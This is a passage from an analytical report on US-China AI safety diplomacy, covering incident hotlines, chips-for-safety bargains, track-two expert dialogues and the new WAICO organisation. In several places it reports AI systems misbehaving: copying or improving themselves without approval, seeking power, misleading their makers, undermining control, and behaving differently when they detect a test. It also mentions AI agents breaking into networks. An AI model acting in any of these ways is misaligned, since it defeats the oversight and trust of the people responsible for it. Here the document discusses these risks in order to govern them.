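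Washington has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn Beijing. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Beijing therefore learns of some incidents sooner, although the rules might not cover an AI system that misbehaves without causing a network breach.

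### The record of US-China hotlines

The two countries opened a direct line between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on another between their defence ministries in 2008. These lines and other senior military contacts have an uneven record in crises.

| Date | Event | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | American officials cannot reach their Chinese counterparts |
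| April 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | Chinese officials leave American calls unanswered for hours |
| October 2020 and January 2021 | Beijing fears an American attack | General Mark Milley calls General Li Zuocheng to reassure him |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | China cancels several military talks |
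| February 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China declines a call between defence ministers |

The crisis lines' failures have political and bureaucratic causes. A Chinese officer may have no authority to speak until the leadership has decided on a position, which can take longer than the crisis allows. Beijing can also refuse a call as a protest. Some Chinese strategists think that reliable crisis lines would make American patrols near China safer and so encourage more of them. Good engineering alone would therefore not give Washington reason to expect an answer during a quarrel over Taiwan.

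An AI channel could work better than crisis communication did in 2023, when the United States wanted to talk to a Chinese government that was angry about what Washington had just done. After an AI incident, the government that made the mistake would usually be the one calling, and the other would have good reason to listen. China has also been willing to give one-way notices, as it did before its 2024 missile test. Communication would be harder after an attack of uncertain origin, when the victim calls to ask whether the other side is responsible. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for giving notice and responding, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

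Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the notification system does not require strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities". Many Chinese arms-control experts, by contrast, think trust must come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, came closer to their view, predicting that the AI talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Both could be right, since giving a warning requires much less of a government than accepting an inspection.

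A government still has to want to send the warning. Suppose an American AI system has entered a Chinese computer network, and reporting this would do Washington 2 units of harm through embarrassment and revealed secrets. If Washington stays silent and China discovers the intrusion, China will mistake it for an attack, which would do the United States 10 units of harm. If a report would prevent that mistake, Washington gains by sending one only when the chance of discovery is above 20 percent, because the expected harm from silence is then greater than 2. Washington therefore gains by hiding the incidents China is least likely to discover, which are the ones China most needs to be warned about.

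If each government promised not to use a voluntary report as grounds for sanctions, the cost of reporting might fall from 2 to 1 and the threshold from 20 to 10 percent. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can similarly avoid some penalties. That system works because an independent agency collects the reports and removes the names. Governments could not be anonymous in a channel with only two members, so they would need to keep their promises even when breaking them would be politically useful.

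### Sharing the means of protection

Rivals have sometimes helped each other handle dangerous technology more safely. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The United States would benefit if the Soviets copied the locks, because a weapon that no rogue officer could fire was less dangerous to Americans, and the locks would not make Soviet missiles more accurate or numerous.

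Few AI safety methods are so easy to separate from capability. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange ways of testing models before release, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September summit did not mention this. It also quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That could include a general method for checking whether a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, but not a set of questions that reveals which steps in making a virus are hardest.

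Protection against theft is a possible starting point for cooperation, because Siddiqui and colleagues found that both China and the United States want to stop outsiders from copying model weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model does. But each country also sees the other as a likely thief. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival model. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. Security advice that helped either country's laboratories keep out criminals would also help them keep out the intelligence agencies of the country that gave the advice.

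Defensive information that soon loses its value may be easier to exchange. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals in both countries, each side could send the other a description of its behaviour and the software flaw it was using. The flaw would be less useful to spies once engineers had repaired it. Stanciuc cites a report in Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, that American officials planned to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats. This would involve the companies that see those threats.

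Poorer countries also need protection, which Chinese diplomats usually discuss as capacity-building. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Earlier that year, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Beijing sees providing computing power, training and models as a way to reduce the danger that these countries will be left behind, and doing so also creates customers for Chinese technology.

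Whether sharing AI with a country makes the world safer depends on what the country receives. Engineers who can repair flaws in a national power grid make AI-assisted attacks less likely to succeed, and local experts who can test imported models give their government some independence from the supplier. Access to powerful models without this expertise could create new victims and new attackers. A recipient might also import the supplier's political restrictions, a concern the China Media Project has raised about the worldwide use of Chinese models.

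Washington and Beijing could jointly pay for cyber defence in poorer countries without helping each other's leading laboratories. But each also wants those countries to depend on it as a supplier. They could reduce this conflict by sending the money through a body that let recipients choose their own equipment and trainers, though each would then risk paying for its rival's exports.

### Chips for safety

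Countries can share warnings and methods without giving up much AI development. If a safety agreement required them to give up more, they would have to decide who bears the loss. In the bargain known as "chips for safety", the United States would relax its export controls on advanced chips, and in return China would accept safety measures such as outside testing, incident reports or monitoring of its data centres.

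Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September 2026 that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. Stanciuc describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Washington then tightened them three days before the Shenzhen summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the fragile détente. Yet in 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, so it does not regard every control as non-negotiable.

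Supporters of a bargain can argue that selling chips to China would compensate it for accepting a limit while it is behind, as Zhao Tingyang's test of Confucian improvement requires. The sale could also help with verification, because the United States would know which chips it had sold and could require each to report its location. The United States could not set such conditions on chips that China makes itself or buys from smugglers.

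Opponents reply that computing power is what makes dangerous AI possible, so giving China more of it in exchange for precautions would also increase China's ability to build dangerous systems. They can add that China has its own reasons to prevent terrorists from using its models and to keep AI under control. If Beijing would take these precautions anyway, offering concessions for them wastes American leverage and encourages other countries to withhold precautions until they get something in return. This objection is strong against a deal in which China promises only to test its models, but weaker against a verified limit on training, which China would have little reason to accept alone.

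The exchange is also hard to reverse. Suppose the United States agreed to deliver 100,000 chips in 20 monthly shipments of 5,000, each following a month in which China had met its commitments. If China withdrew after ten months, it would keep 50,000 chips. This would be a fair trade for measures such as sharing test results and incident reports, which remain useful after an agreement ends. But if China had promised not to train very large models, it would leave the agreement better equipped to train them than when it joined.

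Renting would solve that problem for Washington, because Chinese companies would use American chips in data centres abroad and the United States could end their access if China broke the agreement. That power makes the offer worse for Beijing, since dependence on a foreign supplier is one of the dangers that *anquan* covers. Chinese regulators are suspicious even of chips that Chinese companies can buy outright. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

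If China accepted monitoring in return for goods while American laboratories faced no similar duty, the deal would also imply that only China's conduct needs correcting. Beijing would struggle to defend such a deal in public because it conflicts with the principle of sovereign equality. Chinese negotiators would probably find it easier to accept the same safety duties for both countries, with a separate trade agreement on chips. Each government could then deny that it had exchanged chips for safety commitments, although both would know that the two agreements depended on each other.

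### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The 1992 UN climate convention sets out a principle for dividing costs among unequal countries. All states have a duty to protect the climate, but they have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Rich countries must do more because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to act. China has long supported the principle and negotiates as a developing country.

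If the principle were applied to AI, the countries that build frontier systems would carry the most responsibility, and those that only use them would carry the least. The leading country has created more of the danger, has more expertise and can slow down with less fear of falling behind. By these criteria, the United States would have the largest share of the burden and China the second largest, well above any other country's.

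Each country's share depends heavily on the formula. If the United States and China split the cost of a $100 million fund for AI safety research by economic output, roughly $30 trillion and $19 trillion respectively, the American share would be about $61 million. If they split it by spending on frontier training, and American companies account for four-fifths of that, the American share would be $80 million. If China were exempt as a developing country, the United States would pay everything. Most of the political argument would be about that exemption, because any American government would find it hard to explain why the world's second-largest AI power should pay nothing.

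Disputes over who should bear the cost have weakened climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for developed countries but not for developing countries, including China. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any agreement that bound the United States without also committing developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China became the largest annual emitter about a decade later. The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped the fixed division and let every country set its own target, which brought in both China and the United States but left the targets too weak to meet the agreement's goals.

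A similar list for AI would go out of date even faster, since a company can move from imitation to the frontier in a year or two. Attaching duties to activities would be safer. Any developer that trained a model above a set capability level would have to test it and report incidents, whether the developer was in California, Hangzhou or a country that had never trained one before. Poor countries would have few duties at first without needing a formal exemption, and companies could not escape the rules by moving there. China would lose the benefits of developing-country status, but the rules would not single it out.

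The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows how money can support rules that apply to everyone. It gave developing countries about ten more years to phase out the main harmful chemicals, and a fund financed by richer countries has paid the additional costs of doing so. A ten-year delay would be far too long for AI, but the fund is a useful precedent because a government could receive help with testing and security in return for keeping a common rule.

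Any such scheme would need more than two countries, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit. It also reports that Xi called for the United States and China to address AI's security risks together.

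## Unofficial dialogue: what the track-two records show

Chinese and American experts began meeting to discuss the dangers of AI in 2019, more than four years before their governments did. The experts have proposed much more than the governments have agreed to, including registers of powerful models, compatible ways of testing them, and checks by one state on another. Their texts also give some evidence of whether Chinese specialists reason about AI more like Qin Yaqing, Yan Xuetong or an arms-control negotiator.

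### The four dialogues

The longest-running bilateral dialogue of the four is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen and Minderoo foundations paid for it, and the teams met in neutral countries. The participants specialise in national security and technology, and some have served in government.

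Much of what the two teams have published concerns vocabulary. In Munich in February 2024 they discussed six terms, including "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". Brookings explains that they compared their governments' official definitions instead of looking for one that both could accept. Those definitions can differ greatly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China limited its definition of lethal autonomous weapons to those that nobody can stop once they have started. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that chose its own targets but could be recalled would be autonomous only under the American definition, so a ban on "autonomous weapons" could mean different things to the two governments.

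The teams published parallel glossaries in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) records only one addition since then, in January 2026. The work is slow, but Dong Ting, a CISS researcher, told China Daily that the point was to understand why the two sides define terms differently.

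CISS published a longer report in June 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It draws on the dialogue, but Chinese participants wrote all five of its essays, so it is not evidence of what the Americans accepted.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly for scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, started them in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings up to June 2026, each of which produced a joint statement.

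At the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists asked governments to register all models above a certain capability, including copies of open-source models (IDAIS (2023)). They also wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a "red line". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing that March, listed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers or regulators about these dangers. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

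The Venice statement of September 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, comes closest to arms control. It calls for research into methods that would let states check one another's claims about safety and about large training runs, and proposes an international body through which national authorities would agree on incident reporting and emergency plans.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception by AI systems. Participants cited evidence that some systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them, and called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in both languages, is narrower and deals mainly with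 terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories predicted that such groups would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, produced a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the American delegation. Many of the other delegates came from business, including the chip industry, which helps explain why trade features so prominently in the text.

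The fourth dialogue, which is track 1.5, began in 2023. Its third meeting brought Chinese government agencies and think tanks together with the Asia Society and other American participants in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the agenda covered political trust, trade, and cooperation on AI and other technologies. The table below omits this meeting because an agenda does not show what the participants agreed on.

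### What the texts propose

All the texts in the table are joint except the CISS essays. The Shanghai entry follows the organisers' summary.

| Text | Verification | Capability limits | Incident warnings | Shared testing | Sovereignty | Export controls | Help for poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford scientists, 2023 | audits of companies | red lines, undefined | national tracking | no | no | no | capacity-building |
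| Beijing scientists, 2024 | audit of national rules | five red lines | no | joint research | no | no | shared benefits |
| Venice scientists, 2024 | of companies, later of states | red lines and warning thresholds | yes | mutual recognition of safety rules | no | no | no |
| Shanghai scientists, 2025 | through an international body | red lines | no | no | no | no | no |
| London scientists, 2026 | no | thresholds for delaying release | cyber threats | no | no | no | biosecurity |
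| Digital-economy delegates, 2025 | no | red lines, undefined | no | compatible methods | no | narrow them | no |
| CISS essays, 2026 | called a challenge | military uses only | yes, with a template | limited | no | criticised | yes |

Only the scientists propose international verification, and only they suggest a penalty, the loss of market access. They can ask for more because they will not have to negotiate or enforce the result. The former officials and business delegates ask for steps a ministry could start next month, such as talks on testing methods. They are also more willing to discuss export controls, which the scientists avoid in their statements.

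The scientists' proposals have become more modest. In Venice they wanted ways for states to check one another, whereas in London they asked each leading AI country to build its "domestic capacity" to test models. They still wanted a legal compact, under which models with dangerous cyber capabilities would face testing and a possible delay before release. They may have narrowed their approach because AI-assisted hacking had become an urgent problem by April 2026. The narrower approach also suits both governments better, because action against terrorists and criminals does not require either to restrain the other.

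None of the texts discusses sovereignty, although it is central to Beijing's official doctrine. The omission probably made agreement easier, but it leaves open whether a government could turn inspectors away.

The digital-economy delegates recommended that the two countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. Such an agreement would remove one way of carrying out the threat behind the AI Futures Project's arms-control plan, and with it one of China's reasons for hiding its chips.

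They also described the American emphasis on scale and the Chinese emphasis on spreading AI through the economy as "structurally different yet potentially complementary paths." In the CISS report, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University similarly contrasts an American path centred on models with a Chinese one centred on infrastructure and applications. This is the closest the records come to symbiosis theory, but the contrast is weakening. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

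### Chinese proposals around the May 2026 summit

Several Chinese experts published proposals in the days around Trump's visit to Beijing. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises four of them and notes that they do not represent government policy.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and wanted the two countries to work on narrow issues where they clearly share a risk. Xiao's examples were exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint rehearsals of an AI emergency, work on terminology, and communication about incidents. Most of these are confidence-building measures of a kind familiar to American and Soviet negotiators. The proposal also has a relational element, since Xiao objects to the phrase "AI race" because, in Xiao's view, it increases mistrust.

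Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, would extend the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and eventually to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. Sun would also make it more detailed by dividing nuclear operations into steps and asking what could go wrong if AI were involved in each. For example, an AI system that sorts satellite images for signs of a launch gives no orders, but a false alarm from it could influence the person who does. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses to forbid.

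Most of this is ordinary arms control, but Sun's short essay in the CISS report also draws on several ideas of order without choosing between them. Sun hopes that the two countries will come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors, which is close to Qin's claim that relationships shape identities and interests. Sun also denies wanting a "G2", a world run by the two countries, and says that major powers should "lead by example", an idea that Yan shares with official doctrine.

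Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions for cooperation: reciprocity, a limited scope and openness. Reciprocity would mean that both countries share incident reports and testing methods. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Limiting the scope would keep "AI security" from becoming an excuse to restrict civilian models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Openness would give developing countries a part in global AI governance. This is the proposal closest to sovereign equality. The demand for reciprocity would also suit a traditional arms-control treaty.

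The most hierarchical proposal came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. CICIR argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world toward effective AI governance. It based this claim on the two countries' capabilities, not on moral superiority. Its goal, "constructive strategic stability", adapts a term from nuclear strategy. CICIR and Cai could both support a dialogue between Washington and Beijing, but they would probably disagree about whether its results should bind anyone else.

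These four proposals are hard to classify as either relational or Western. All of them contain practical measures that an American specialist might have suggested, and the Chinese ideas show up more in the reasons given for the measures and in the views on who should take part. None of the five essays in the CISS report mentions relationality, tianxia, humane authority or symbiosis by name.

### Mutual interest and trust

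R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says the talks have happened in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings' *From Geneva*, 2026). Each side worries that AI could start a conflict neither wants, or help terrorists. These worries were enough to keep the dialogue going through the pandemic and several changes in the official relationship, including China's suspension of official arms-control talks in 2024.

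This counts against a simple version of the claim that relationships must come first, but Qin's theory can accommodate some of it. Brookings (2025) describes the teams as consistent, and people who have met for seven years may understand and trust one another even if their governments do not. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague, has seen sudden progress follow meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, much as a relational theorist would expect. But Edelman also says that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake, whereas Qin and Nordin treat keeping a process going as an end in itself. New dangers could also explain the sudden progress, because AI changed so much over those years. The dialogue's survival is a fairly easy test in any case, since the participants give up little by exchanging definitions.

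Chinese participants disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. In August 2026 Dong Ting rejected the usual sequence of rebuilding trust and then cooperating, arguing that "the logic is sound, but the order is wrong." *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) points out that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because the two sides did not trust each other. Dong wants independent bodies to run tests that others can repeat, and AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of their actions. Cryptography could let a developer prove some facts about these records without revealing the model.

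Dong complains that American companies and institutions largely set the standards for judging American models, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos model followed political alliances more than safety records. Dong also thinks verification will be hard because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. The checks would therefore have to be continuous and designed by both countries. An arms-control specialist in Washington could accept almost all of this reasoning.

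The clearest statement that trust must come first is in a text that Americans also endorsed, so the disagreement about trust does not simply follow nationality. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations delegates concluded that avoiding an extreme separation of the two economies would depend on "rebuilding trust as the primary prerequisite". They were writing about trade and technology in general, and they called for urgent talks on AI safety, so it is unclear whether they would apply this conclusion there.

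Xiao (2026) takes a middle position in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, arguing that official talks need only "a minimum level of mutual confidence". Xiao advises both governments against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The new chip controls before the Shenzhen summit did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting, but their effect on the working-level dialogue is harder to judge.

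### From unofficial talks to official agreements

Brookings' strongest claim of influence concerns nuclear weapons. Its paper *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says five years of discussions with CISS laid the groundwork for the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024. The timing fits, and the experts in the discussions had already identified human control over nuclear launches as an area of agreement.

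The American half of the policy had another source, however. The Biden administration had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, by giving Chinese experts time to examine the idea before their government had to answer. Neither government has published internal records that could confirm this.

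The incident channel is a more recent candidate. The scientists proposed international cooperation on incident reporting in Venice in 2024, and Xiao proposed a bilateral mechanism in May 2026. In the June report, Qi Haotian of Peking University set out the minimum a message should contain: when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident the sender was about who was responsible, whether anyone might have faked the signs, and what the sender was doing to contain it. On 3 September Xiao suggested that government agencies start by naming emergency contacts. Washington proposed the channel to Beijing 17 days later.

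The sequence suggests influence, but the United States made the proposal after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers, and American think tanks had published their own designs. The evidence of influence will be stronger if the governments adopt something like Qi's message format. Qi wants officials to use the line to find out whether an incident is real and spreading, rather than to assign blame. That would help with false alarms but would not set the threshold for sending a message.

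Concern about loss of control may have spread through the people who took part in these dialogues. After the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The passage on loss of control in China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published six months later, resembles the first two red lines. Three signatories of the red lines, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, became leading figures in CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues see its creation as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty.

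But China's leaders have other sources of advice. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer about losing control of an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. In his July 2026 speech, Xi made his first known reference to loss of control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may have meant something broader than the technical failures that worry Western safety researchers, because an essay in the Party's theory journal had just linked human control to preserving human judgment and power.

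None of the scientists' more demanding proposals, such as capability thresholds, international audits or conditions on market access, has become an official agreement.

### Closed rooms and selected participants

These meetings are private, so the published texts do not show how the arguments went. Privacy lets experts try out ideas and lets governments disown them, a "total deniability" that Edelman describes as one of the benefits of track two. This deniability also makes influence very hard to trace, because an official who borrows an idea has no reason to say where it came from. Private meetings still carry risks. Guest and Williams, in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that participants could spread knowledge useful for building dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their country can do.

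Joint texts also hide disagreement, because participants tend to leave out what they cannot settle. Even an agreed text can differ between languages. In the English version of the London statement, the scientists ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they ask states to commit to working *together* on prevention. The stated stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The difference in numbers looks like a translator's mistake, but the absence of "together" from the English matters more because a government could satisfy that sentence by acting alone.

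The participants are unrepresentative of either country's elite, because people who join a dialogue on catastrophic risk usually already think the risk is serious. The same people also appear in more than one dialogue. Xiao, for example, belongs to both the Brookings dialogue and the digital-economy delegation, so agreement between the two records is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were separate. Some important companies are also missing. The signatories of the first four scientists' statements include people from Anthropic, Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek.

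Access to decision-makers is uncertain in both countries. CISS does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, so its experts can reach officials, though officials may ignore their advice. These ties may also discourage the experts from publishing anything that contradicts policy. The American participants have government experience but can't commit the current administration. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI while governments have the power to act. Xiao adds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry taking part could make later travel harder.

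Official talks could help with some of this. Kyle Chan of Brookings told China Daily that even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

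## Multilateral institutions: the United Nations, WAICO and smaller groups

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the other 191 members of the United Nations. Some of them host large data centres or have their own AI companies, and a developer that disliked American or Chinese rules could move to one of them. A wider institution could cover these countries too, but governments would first have to settle who belongs to it and who makes its decisions.

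### Three designs and the ideas behind them

One design is a body open to all states, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A second is a group that admits only countries that have the technology, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven exporters of nuclear equipment founded that group in the 1970s, after India set off a test explosion using imported nuclear technology. They agreed on export rules among themselves and later admitted other countries, including China in 2004.

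In the third design, two powers write the rules and then invite other countries to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began roughly this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won some changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. China denounced the treaty and did not join until 1992.

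China's official doctrine of sovereign equality supports the open body, which gives every government a say. Zhao Tingyang also wants every country to belong, but to an institution that could overrule a government that refused an inspection. His objection to players who also make the rules counts against both smaller designs.

In Yan Xuetong's theory, a group's membership matters less than how its leader behaves. A small group, or even two countries, could lead legitimately if they obeyed their own rules first and other countries chose to follow. Symbiosis theory would suit an open body whose members have unequal duties. For example, countries that make chips would report their sales.

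Qin Yaqing's relational governance suits a small group of states that adds members slowly. Two states have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528, so a global institution would need rules as well as relationships. Qin's theory also does not clearly favour starting with China and the United States, whose relationship is important but not close.

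### WAICO: proposal, members and powers

China's contribution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is formally an open body. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, warning that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents the proposal as a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the "digital and intelligent divide".

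Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. Xi Jinping announced the organisation's creation the next day. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists the original signatories, and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed two weeks later.

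| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
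| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. None of the 37 in the table belongs to the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which are in the BRICS group of emerging economies with China, are also missing. China is the only country in the table with AI developers near the frontier, although Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, pointed out that Russia has its own large language models.

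Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO as the first body of its kind. The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union launched in 2020, is older, but it was not established by treaty.

WAICO was still not operating in November 2026. Two days after Xi's announcement, Xinhua described WAICO's formal establishment as still to come. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first member to ratify and would push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical help for the Global South (Xinhua).

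Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. The instruction suggests that China is the depositary, the state or person who keeps a treaty's official records. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for many global treaties, but host governments commonly fill the role too.

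According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xinhua's July account mentions provisions on organs, decision-making and membership but does not describe them. The official announcements do not name the organs or give a voting rule, a formula for members' contributions, or the number of ratifications needed for entry into force. The Chinese legislature's published decision approves the agreement in one sentence and does not reproduce its text.

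Xinhua lists three priorities for WAICO's work. It will help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, and encourage members to build open-source software together. It will also support the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications ministries, adds harmonising technical standards to this list.

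None of these accounts mentions testing models, inspecting developers or checking whether members keep their commitments. Xinhua also reassures governments that joining will place no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. That probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it leaves open who would decide whether a constraint is necessary.

WAICO could still acquire a safety role. If its members harmonised their standards for testing AI, they would need to agree on which dangers to test for. In its early years after 1957, the IAEA also attracted members mainly by offering help with nuclear technology, and most of its inspection work came later. But the IAEA's founding statute provided for inspectors, and nothing comparable appears in the official accounts of WAICO.

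### A supplement to the United Nations or a network centred on China

Supporters present WAICO as an addition to the United Nations that serves countries with little AI of their own. Guterres called it a "natural development" of the initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, and told the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The membership partly supports this reading. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa have working relations with both Washington and Beijing, and joining does not stop them from cooperating with anyone else. In November China's Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. It also complained that this governance is fragmented, although setting up another organisation could fragment it further.

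The United Nations has so far had little role in WAICO beyond the declarations of support. In CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme said her agency hoped to be invited to take part, and that WAICO was so far mainly an arrangement between countries.

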